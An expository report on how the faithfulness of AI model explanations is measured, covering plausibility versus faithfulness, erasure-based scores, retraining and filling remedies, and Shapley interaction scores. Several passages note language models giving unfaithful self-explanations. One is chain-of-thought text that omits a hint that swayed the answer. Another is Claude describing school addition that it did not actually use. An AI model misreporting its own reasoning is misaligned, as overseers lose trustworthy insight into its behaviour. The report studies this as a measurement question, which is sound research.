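# Measuring whether explanations of AI models are faithful, and why the measures fall short for interactive explanations

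## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation of an AI model describes why the model gave a certain output, or how it arrives at its outputs in general. The explanation is faithful to the extent that this description is correct. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the output was right or whether the explanation convinces its reader.

Faithfulness matters most when someone treats an explanation as evidence. In the United States, a creditor who rejects a loan application must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, and lenders who use machine learning for such decisions need a way to identify those reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that both the text of the rules and the purpose of the legislation require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the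 model's decision. They also mention the developer who looks for the cause of a model's error. An unfaithful explanation leads that developer to fix the wrong thing.

### The explained model and the forms of explanation

The explained model is the model that an explanation is about. It takes an input and returns an output. A lender's model, for example, takes an application form and returns an approval or a refusal, while a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes and returns text. A neural network computes its output through a long series of calculations, and its internal state at any point is a list of numbers called its activations. The network learns the rules for deciding a case during training, and nobody writes them down, so even its developers cannot look up the reasons for a decision.

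Suppose a lender uses a model simple enough to know completely. It refuses every applicant who has both missed a payment in the past year and earns less than $30,000. It approves everyone else and ignores the rest of the form. The model refuses an applicant who missed a payment in the past year, earns $25,000 and started her job three months ago.

A feature attribution explains the refusal by giving each part of the input a number for its importance, such as 0.5 for the missed payment, 0.5 for the income and 0 for the time in the job. For text, the parts are words or fragments of words, and the numbers often appear as a heat map over the passage. One method is to delete or mask one word at a time and record how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several other families of methods. A rationale picks out part of the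 input without numbers ("missed payment, income"), and developers often make one by keeping the highest-scoring parts of a feature attribution. A counterfactual input is a changed version of the original, here the same form without the missed payment, which the model approves.

Written reasons are ordinary sentences, such as "we refused the application because of a missed payment and a low income". A system can produce its output and then write the reasons, write the reasons first and base the output on them, or, in a third design that Sun notes, generate both together. Reasons written after the output cannot have influenced it, though they may still correctly describe what did. A language model's own account of why it answered as it did is called a self-explanation, and the reasoning text it writes before the answer is called its chain of thought.

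Other explanations describe the model's internal mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked it for the capital of the state where Dallas is. Inside the model, they found activity that represented "Dallas is in Texas" and then connected to a separate fact, that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the Texas part with its California counterpart, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds two more forms of explanation: a simpler model that imitates the original, such as a small decision tree, and a set of typical examples from the data.

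In all these cases the reader usually receives one fixed explanation. An interactive explanation develops as a user asks questions, tests things or changes them, and the explainer responds. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe a doctor whose system warns of possible heart failure in a patient. The doctor wants to know which factors matter most, how the patient compares with others, and how the prognosis changes if some of the factors change. They write that, at its best, the exchange would resemble two doctors working on a diagnosis together.

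Some papers use "interactive explanation" in a different sense. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, call an explanation "interactive" when it scores pairs of words or pairs of phrases. The interaction is between parts of the input, and no user takes part. In one of their fact-checking examples, one such pair joins "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". Scoring pairs is useful in cases like the invented lender, whose model refuses only when the missed payment and the low income occur together. Two separate scores of 0.5 do not reveal that. This report calls this second kind a feature-interaction explanation and always uses "interactive explanation" to mean the exchange with a user.

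### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much later work starts from a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out with some force. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. (The vocabulary is untidy. Some authors write "fidelity" for faithfulness, and in research on made-up facts "faithful" often means that a text sticks to the material the user supplied, a use that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists as a source of confusion. A summary can be true to its source article in that sense whatever went on inside the model.)

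It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. For example, developers can train a separate component to explain a model's decisions, using explanations written by people. The component will learn to produce what a person would have written, but nothing in its training ties its text to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation beside it, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

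Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because they would accept the answers that come with sensible-looking maps, even though every map is false about the model. Better decisions by users therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Ratings of explanation quality cannot establish it either, because a person who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not have needed one. This argument counts against using people as graders, but not against asking them to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation alone, a role Jacovi and Goldberg also describe.

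An explanation can also look wrong and be faithful. Gilpin and colleagues mention a heat map over cancer images that highlights the name of the hospital. The name is medically irrelevant, but the map is faithful to a model that had learned to rely on where the image was taken. A reader who rejected the map as implausible would miss a serious flaw in the model. But the reader could not tell from the map alone that the model was at fault, because a strange heat map may come from a bad model or a bad explanation method, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*. Trusting an unfaithful explanation because it looks plausible is more dangerous. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites work by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues in which people often found a language model's self-explanation persuasive even though the answer was incorrect.

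Experiments also show that making explanations more plausible does not reliably make them more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares methods that use explanations to train a model away from a shortcut, a misleading cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Two of the methods made explanations more plausible but raised the faithfulness score less reliably. Another made the model more robust against the shortcut but could lower the faithfulness score.

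### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

By 2020, researchers had shown that many explanation methods were not faithful, usually by finding a case where the method failed. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because such a case can always be found. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it must differ from that reasoning for some inputs. Under a yes-or-no standard, one such input is enough to label a method unfaithful.

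They proposed asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, and where. A method might do well on film reviews but badly on question answering, or it might be trustworthy for only some inputs to a given model. They left it to others to decide how to turn this into a number. That decision matters because a method with small errors everywhere could get the same average as one with rare, gross errors. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the right measure depends on the situation, since safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs, while faithfulness matters less for others. Shanklin and colleagues go further and argue that the general requirement is itself incompletely specified.

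### Behaviour and process

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's reasoning, while Shanklin and colleagues define it by the model's behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls these explanatory faithfulness and behavioural faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness when its steps match the model's internal steps. More exactly, explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation to be an algorithm whose stages correspond to the model's layers. The activations it predicts at each layer must closely match the real ones over some range of inputs, so explanatory faithfulness is also a matter of degree.

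An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without being faithful to how the model computed them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any working. If a user then asks how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, with a carried 1. Anthropic found that the model had instead used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. The school method predicts the model's answer here and for any other sum the model gets right, but it is a false account of how the model computed 95.

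Which kind of faithfulness someone needs depends on what they want to do. A correct account of the model's behaviour is enough for a loan applicant who asks what to change. Someone who wants to know whether a model will keep behaving well in untested situations will find an account of its process more useful, because two processes can give the same outputs on every case tested so far and different outputs on the next one.

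### Accuracy and completeness

An explanation is accurate if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. Subhash and colleagues describe accuracy as the absence of false positives, which are factors the explanation includes even though they did not matter, and completeness as the absence of false negatives, which are factors that mattered but that the explanation omits.

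The invented lender can write to its applicant in several ways:

- "Your missed payment counted against you." This is accurate and incomplete, because her income counted too.
- "Your missed payment, your income and your short time in the job counted against you." This is complete and inaccurate, because the model ignores time in the job.
- "Your missed payment was the only thing that counted against you." This leaves out the same fact as the first letter, and the word "only" turns the omission into a falsehood.

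The applicant can act on the first letter because she would get the loan without the missed payment. The second might persuade her to stay in the same job for another year with no benefit. An auditor who wants to know whether the model penalizes low earners would prefer the second letter, since the first leaves that information out. Subhash and colleagues similarly contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The scientist can rule out a false lead but has no way to notice one that the explanation leaves out.

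Researchers disagree about how much an omission should count against an explanation's faithfulness. A common test of language models adds a hint to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and marks the chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text does not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such a chain of thought may only be incomplete, because any short narrative must leave out most of a large computation. When they drew many samples for each question, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time, which is consistent with their view. Extra samples made little difference for hints placed in metadata or conveyed by visual marks, which fits their view much less well. Users also normally see only one chain of thought,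 so they would not see an influential hint that is mentioned only in another sample.

### Why every score is indirect

Anyone can check an explanation of the invented lender against its rule, but there is no such rule to consult for a real neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers who have the model can read every number in it exactly and repeat any run. However, they lack a translation of those numbers into reasons, and the tools that attempt one provide only a partial one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tool.

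Researchers test explanations indirectly, by checking things that should be true if the explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests in use to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be at fault. The second is that a model that decides similarly on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so its explanations should also be similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently, so researchers can check a heat map directly by erasing the words it marks as important and seeing whether the output changes.

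All three assumptions can fail. The addition method taught in school and Claude's parallel paths produce the same sums by different processes, which violates the first assumption. The lender's model violates the last, because the missed payment and the low income only have an effect in combination. A score that relies on one of these assumptions can therefore be wrong when the assumption fails, even if the measurement is flawless.

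It must also be possible for a bad explanation to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any check, and cites explanation methods whose output stays the same after someone replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones. Such explanations may look sensible on every input, but they cannot describe what the model learned.

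## Scores that remove or change parts of the input

Most scores for feature attributions and rationales measure how the model's output changes when an evaluator alters the input based on the explanation, for example by deleting the words it marks as important. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) describes most of the mainstream scores as removal-based. The approach is attractive partly because the evaluator needs neither a list of the model's true reasons nor access to its activations.

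One invented example illustrates all the scores below. A model reads film reviews and returns the probability that a review is negative. One review is simplified to three words, "dull", "not" and "worth", and the table gives the model's output for every combination of them.

| Words the model receives | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| dull | 0.50 |
| not | 0.20 |
| worth | 0.20 |
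| dull, not | 0.60 |
| dull, worth | 0.55 |
| not, worth | 0.80 |
| dull, not, worth | 0.90 |

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language tasks in which people had marked the relevant passages, defined two scores that are still in common use. Write x for the full input, R for the rationale, and s for the probability that the model gives to the class it originally chose. Then:

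comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the rationale is removed, so a high value suggests that the prediction depended on it. Sufficiency is the fall when everything except the rationale is removed. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means that the rationale was nearly enough on its own. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the rationale, which *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) interprets as a sign that the attribution may not be faithful.

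If the rationale is "dull", the model gives 0.80 without it, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. With "dull" alone the model gives 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. For the rationale "not", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. "Not" has the better (higher) comprehensiveness and "dull" has the better (lower) sufficiency, so the two scores rank the rationales in opposite orders. This happens because deleting a word and keeping only that word are different experiments, not because either score contains a measurement error.

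The longer rationale "not worth" beats both single words on both scores, with 0.40 and 0.10. The two words do act together in this model, but length alone also helps. A rationale consisting of the whole review would get a perfect sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.80, the highest possible here, while explaining nothing. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of similar length. Sun fixes the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) deleted from each input, because otherwise more text would be deleted for explanations that score whole phrases than for those that score single words. Sun also deletes the same average number of tokens at random, as a baseline that any useful explanation should beat.

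A feature attribution only ranks the words, so the evaluator must also choose how many of the top words to count as important. *ERASER* cut the ranking at the average length of the rationales that people had marked for the same task. It also offered a score averaged over cuts at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* used cuts at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%.

Chan and colleagues also describe scores that count a change in the model's probabilities only if it changes the predicted class. One is the smallest fraction of the input that the evaluator must delete, in order of importance, before the model switches class.

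Generated text has no predicted class that could change. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead gives a language model only the selected sentences of its source, or only the others, and measures how far the new text still supports the original statement. The scores then measure how much support remains rather than how much is lost, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness become the good results. One weakness of this version is that a model may have learned the facts during training and can repeat them even after the evaluator removes the sentences it used.

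### Deletion and insertion curves

Instead of choosing a cut, an evaluator can delete the features one after another, most important first, and plot the model's probability along the way. This is the deletion curve. A good ranking makes it fall early, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blank input and adds the features back in the same order. There a large area is better. Here are both curves for two rankings of the three words, with the area computed by joining the points with straight lines:

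| Ranking | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, not, worth | 0.90, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.53 |
| not, dull, worth | 0.90, 0.55, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.43 |

The ranking that starts with "not" scores better on deletion, while the one that starts with "dull" scores better on insertion. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree in the same way. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two curves into one number by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. In the example, this gives 0.03 for the ranking that starts with "dull" and 0.02 for the other, which hides the clear disagreement between deletion and insertion because the combined scores are nearly equal.

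The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall in probability over the deletion steps:

AOPC = average over k of [s(x) − s(x without its top k features)]

The ranking that starts with "dull" gets (0.10 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.53, and the one that starts with "not" gets (0.35 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.62. A higher AOPC is better. If AOPC and the deletion area use the same steps, they always put two rankings for a given input in the same order, because AOPC measures the area above the same curve. The multi-cut average in *ERASER* is an AOPC for comprehensiveness, and there is an analogous version for sufficiency.

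Whether a higher or lower score is better varies between papers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deletes 5% of the tokens at a time and plots how often the model's answer flips, so a better explanation has a larger area under the deletion curve and a smaller area under the insertion curve.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

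Rankings throw away the actual numbers in an attribution. If an attribution gives one word 0.35 and another 0.10, those numbers can also serve as predictions of how far the output will fall when the words go. Shanklin and colleagues set out two scores that test such predictions. Infidelity is the average squared error:

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of importance numbers and I is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The product φ·I multiplies each feature's importance by the size of its change and adds up the results. If the change deletes whole words, the product is the sum of those words' importance numbers. A perfect score is zero.

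To compute faithfulness correlation, the evaluator removes random, equally sized sets of features and measures the correlation between the predicted and observed falls in the model's output. The best value is 1. Doubling every number in the attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity.

Suppose an attribution method deletes one word at a time and reports the fall: 0.10 for "dull", 0.35 for "not" and 0.30 for "worth". An evaluator who also deletes single words will find an infidelity of 0 and a correlation of 1, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the attribution. Deleting pairs gives a different result:

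| Deleted words | Predicted fall | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|
| dull, not | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| dull, worth | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| not, worth | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Infidelity is now 0.07 and the correlation is −0.98. The same attribution now scores as almost exactly backwards instead of perfect, because the evaluator deleted two words instead of one. An infidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes the evaluator made to the input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines low infidelity as faithfulness under a particular distribution of changes.

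A simpler check compares the sum of the importance numbers with the fall in the model's output when every feature is removed. In the example, the sum is 0.75 and the fall is 0.80. Some attribution methods make the two equal by construction, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these methods pass trivially.

### Unfamiliar inputs

All of these scores use a change in the output as evidence that the missing part mattered. But a model trained on whole photographs or sentences may never have processed a photograph full of grey holes or a sentence with half its words gone. Its output may change because the input is unlike its training data, even if the missing part played no role in the original decision.

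Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new model trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still held enough information to classify most of them correctly, so much of the original model's drop in accuracy probably came from how unfamiliar the photographs looked. Hooker and colleagues also built artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information, and removed the useless ones first. Accuracy should have held until all 12 useless features were gone, but it fell quickly.

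Language models have the same problem. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) took models that had been trained in the ordinary way and tested them on inputs in which a placeholder replaced every word. The models did worse than if they had always predicted the most common class, which would be the sensible choice for such inputs. Sufficiency is especially prone to this problem because measuring it involves deleting everything outside the rationale. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) lists the resulting unfamiliar inputs as a known difficulty.

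Masking also makes comparisons between models less reliable. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can get very different faithfulness scores from masking. Under a decision-flip score, an input whose predicted class never changes under masking receives the maximum penalty, however good the explanation is. The score therefore partly reflects how the model responds to inputs with many placeholders, rather than the quality of the explanation.

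For images, the evaluator also has to choose what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores, using over 2,000 photographs and fillers such as black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed with the filler. They also proved that the problem exists even for a model that only multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero changes this model's output by the weight times the pixel's value, while adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value was. A black pixel, whose value is zero, can therefore have a large weight and affect the output greatly under noise but not at all under zero filling. Different attribution methods are optimal in the two cases, although the model is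 the same and completely known.

In tests by Picard and colleagues, insertion rankings looked much more stable than deletion rankings, but for a bad reason. The insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of filler, and about 80% of the insertion score came from inputs far from anything familiar to the model, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly familiar inputs. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion mainly rewards whichever attribution moves the input out of this unfamiliar region in the fewest steps.

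### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), lets a model learn what the damaged inputs look like. For each attribution method, they computed a heat map for every training and test image. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, at five levels from 10% to 90%, and trained new models from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy drops sharply, the heat maps had highlighted pixels with useful information. On the artificial data, ROAR exposed the bad ranking because accuracy held until the informative features started being removed. On photographs, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and only methods that combine many noisy heat maps in particular ways clearly beat chance.

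ROAR takes a lot of computing. The experiments used 540 modified image datasets, with five training runs for each setting. A more serious problem is that ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one being explained. In the example of the invented lender, the model uses only missed payments and income. A correct explanation would name those two things, so ROAR would delete both from the forms and train a new model on what is left. If time in the job happened to predict refusals well, the new model would learn to use it and accuracy would barely fall, which would make the correct explanation look worthless.

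Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that they were testing a different model, but argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence because the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the input. They tried to address this by removing more and more of the input and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy was gone. ROAR also gives an accuracy for a whole method over a whole dataset, so an applicant can't use it to check whether her own letter is faithful.

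Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found another fault in ROAR that may explain some of the worst ratings it gives. Many attribution methods give negative numbers to features that lower the model's score for the chosen class. Suppose fur is weak evidence for "cat" and stronger evidence for "dog". It can get a negative number in cat pictures and a positive one in dog pictures. ROAR removes the features with the highest numbers first, so it removes fur from the dog pictures and leaves it in the cat pictures. Fur then perfectly separates cats from dogs in the new training set. The retrained model does well, which lowers the explanation's ROAR rating.

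Cai and colleagues prefer to fix ROAR by reversing it. The evaluator keeps the highest-scoring features, removes the rest, retrains the model, and counts high accuracy as good. In their small experiments, all three attribution methods did worse than random under ROAR, as in the 2018 study. Under the reversed procedure, integrated gradients, the method with the strongest theoretical backing, came first each time. They treat this as support for the new procedure, but the support is modest because it assumes, based on theory, that integrated gradients really is the best of the three. On a large classifier of a newer design, integrated gradients was nearly indistinguishable from random.

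Their fastest version starts from the explained model and adjusts only its final layer, which turns the features the model has detected into a class. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this ran 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves most of the explained model intact, so the objection that the retrained model is a different model applies less to it than to ROAR. However, the adjusted final layer can still use the detected features in ways the original did not.

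### Better filling

Another possible remedy is to make the holes less obvious. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that a hole's position can reveal the answer. In a task where the model must classify an object as being on the left or the right, a good heat map marks the object and the evaluator blanks it out. A retrained model can then get the answer from the hole's position alone. To test how much this matters on real data, they trained a classifier on only the outlines of the removed areas. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with the full images.

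Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise to hide the pattern. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. They then ranked eight attribution methods using two procedures, one that removed the most important pixels first and one that removed the least important first. With plain filling and retraining, there was almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.01). With the new filling, the rank correlation rose to 0.61.

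With this filling, the rankings with and without retraining also nearly matched, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues concluded that evaluators could skip retraining. Without it, scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes, and the test again used the model being explained rather than a retrained one.

Filling a gap with an average of its neighbours relies on a stronger assumption about the input, that neighbouring values resemble each other. This is reasonable for pixels, but nobody can average "dull" and "worth" to fill the gap left by "not". Evaluators of language models often substitute a fixed placeholder, which keeps the length of the text stable but may be as unfamiliar to the model as text with the word missing. Cai and colleagues also note that many attribution methods measure importance relative to a particular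 blank, such as a black image, so a test with a different filler may penalize these methods for measuring something different from what it tests.

Later tests have not found a filler that settles the rankings. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that popular scores, including ROAD, still gave inconsistent results across models, datasets and lengths of training. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing fillers they examined, including gaps painted in by another model, removed the information while keeping the image familiar. The classifier still made confident predictions on most images made entirely of filler. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate filler for each model, an image that brings the activations just before the model's output to zero. This reduced the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar,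 but did not eliminate it.

### Training for partial inputs

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* makes partial inputs familiar to a model through a small change to fine-tuning, the last stage of training, in which the model learns a particular task. Half of each batch of examples stays whole. In the other half, placeholders replace a random share of the words, from none to all. The models lost no accuracy on whole inputs, and they now gave sensible outputs on fully masked ones. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, occasionally more, and was unstable on two tasks.

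*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) makes a general case for building models this way. The evaluator can then delete words and test the same model that people will use, without retraining it. The evaluator can also search directly for the explanation with the best score, although the number of possible word combinations makes that search hard. I find no such benefit for a model already in service.

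A lender that has bought a finished model cannot apply the remedy without changing that model, and an explanation of the changed model may not hold for the original.

A similar gap arises within a single system in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026). Its image classifier can work from a picture in which noise hides everything outside a selected region, so the region is faithful by construction to the prediction made from that masked picture. The region may not be faithful to the prediction made from the whole picture, so the study tests this separately with insertion and deletion curves. The regions scored better than a standard method on the area under both curves, although the standard method's curves were steeper at the start.

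*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes furthest by making the training requirement part of its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in those ways. This rules out scores that only reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs. But the definition also conflates whether an explanation is correct with whether an erasure test can show that it is. An attribution for an ordinary model could correctly identify what the model relied on and still fail the definition because the model wasn't trained on changed inputs.

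### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now widely accept the objection that simple scores test models on unfamiliar inputs, but they still use these scores regularly. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six language models. Retraining a large language model for every attribution method would be far too expensive, and most evaluators cannot choose how the model was originally trained.

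Papers now do more to check these scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* evaluates its image explanations with two kinds of filling for the removed parts and measures how much the results depend on the choice. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the relevant content, instead of blanking it out, and compares the effect with that of deleting an equal number of randomly chosen items. Comparing with random deletions helps with confusion that any deletion would cause in the model, but it cannot remove confusion that depends on which parts are missing, such as that caused by a hole in the shape of the object.

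Researchers have also begun to optimize explanations to score well, which makes a high score weaker evidence. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimized explanations for the insertion curve and then examined the model's internal computation. A high insertion score showed that the selected pixels were enough to produce the answer, but not that the model had originally reached that answer through the same internal computation. The study also found that black images with no content could be made to produce high confidence.

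## Inputs that act together, and explanations that name combinations

In the film-review example, importance numbers that perfectly predicted the effect of deleting one word were almost exactly backwards for deleting two. Other numbers would have done better, but no three numbers can correctly predict the effect of every deletion, because a feature attribution gives each word a fixed contribution, and in this model the contribution of "not" depends on the words around it. Adding "not" raises the probability of "negative" by 0.10 when the other word is "dull" and by 0.60 when it is "worth".

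The same difficulty arises with the invented lender, whose model refuses a loan only when an applicant has both problems. The attribution gives each problem 0.5. If each problem separately added 50 percentage points to the chance of refusal in a second lender's model, the attribution would be the same. An applicant who fixes one of her two problems is sure of a loan from the first lender and has an even chance with the second, but she cannot tell from the scores which lender she is dealing with.

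### Shapley values

Many attribution methods handle such cases by averaging. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For the film review, the calculation adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each word adds:

| Order of adding | "dull" adds | "not" adds | "worth" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull, not, worth | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
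| dull, worth, not | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| not, dull, worth | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| not, worth, dull | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| worth, dull, not | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| worth, not, dull | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The averages add up to 0.80, the whole difference between the full review and an empty one. "Dull" has a large effect alone, while "not" and "worth" matter mainly together. But the averages make it look as if the three words matter separately and about equally.

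Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, give an even simpler case, a model that computes X1 + 2·X2·X3. If all three inputs go from 0 to 1, each gets a Shapley value of 1. But setting X2 or X3 back to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting X1 back lowers it by only 1. Sivill and Flach instead give one score to each group of interacting inputs, here 1 for X1 and 2 for X2 and X3 together. This works well when a model splits cleanly into groups. In the film review, however, every word interacts at least slightly with the others, so a strict version of the method would put all three words in one group with a score of 0.80.

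### Scoring a pair

The interaction between two words is what they add together beyond what each adds separately. For "not" and "worth" in a review without "dull", it is

0.80 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50

and in a review with "dull" it is

0.90 − 0.60 − 0.55 + 0.50 = 0.25.

The Shapley interaction index averages these results over the possible surroundings. With three words, each pair has only two surroundings, which count equally, so the index is 0.375 for "not" and "worth", −0.125 for "dull" and "not", and −0.175 for "dull" and "worth". Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) interpret a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy in *shapiq*, a software package for computing such scores. "Dull" is partly redundant here because "not worth" already makes the review negative.

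A user might want to add these pair scores to the Shapley values to get a fuller account, but the sum comes out wrong. The Shapley values already account for the entire 0.80, and the pairs add another 0.075, which gives 0.975 for the full review instead of 0.90. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, trace the trouble to the conditions that define the scores. For single features, four natural conditions leave the Shapley values as the only solution:

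- the scores add up to the total change in output;
- features that the model treats alike get equal scores;
- a feature that never matters gets zero;
- if a model is the sum of two others, so are its scores.

Once combinations get scores too, many different indices meet all four conditions. The Shapley interaction index drops the first and substitutes another.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues keep all four conditions and choose the scores that best reconstruct the model's output on every subset of the features. They call this property faithfulness. If v(S) is the output when the model receives only the features in S, the scores minimize

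error = sum over S of μ(S) · [v(S) − sum of the scores of all groups inside S]²

The groups inside S include the empty one, whose score is the output for an empty input. The weight μ(S) sets how much each subset counts. It is infinite for the empty and full inputs, so the scores must match the model's outputs for those two exactly. The user also chooses the size of the largest groups that get a score. If that size is one, the results are the ordinary Shapley values.

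For the film review with scores up to pairs, Faith-Shap gives 0.44 to "dull", 0.14 each to "not" and "worth", and the same three pair scores as the Shapley interaction index. The reconstructions are:

| Words the model receives | Model's output | From Shapley values | From Faith-Shap with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| dull | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| not | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
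| worth | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| dull, not | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| dull, worth | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| not, worth | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| dull, not, worth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The largest error falls from 0.19 to 0.04. R², a common measure of the share of the variation in the outputs that the scores reproduce, rises from 0.82 to 0.98. The Shapley values are already the best three numbers by this measure, so their remaining error comes from the form of the explanation, and a better attribution method could not remove it.

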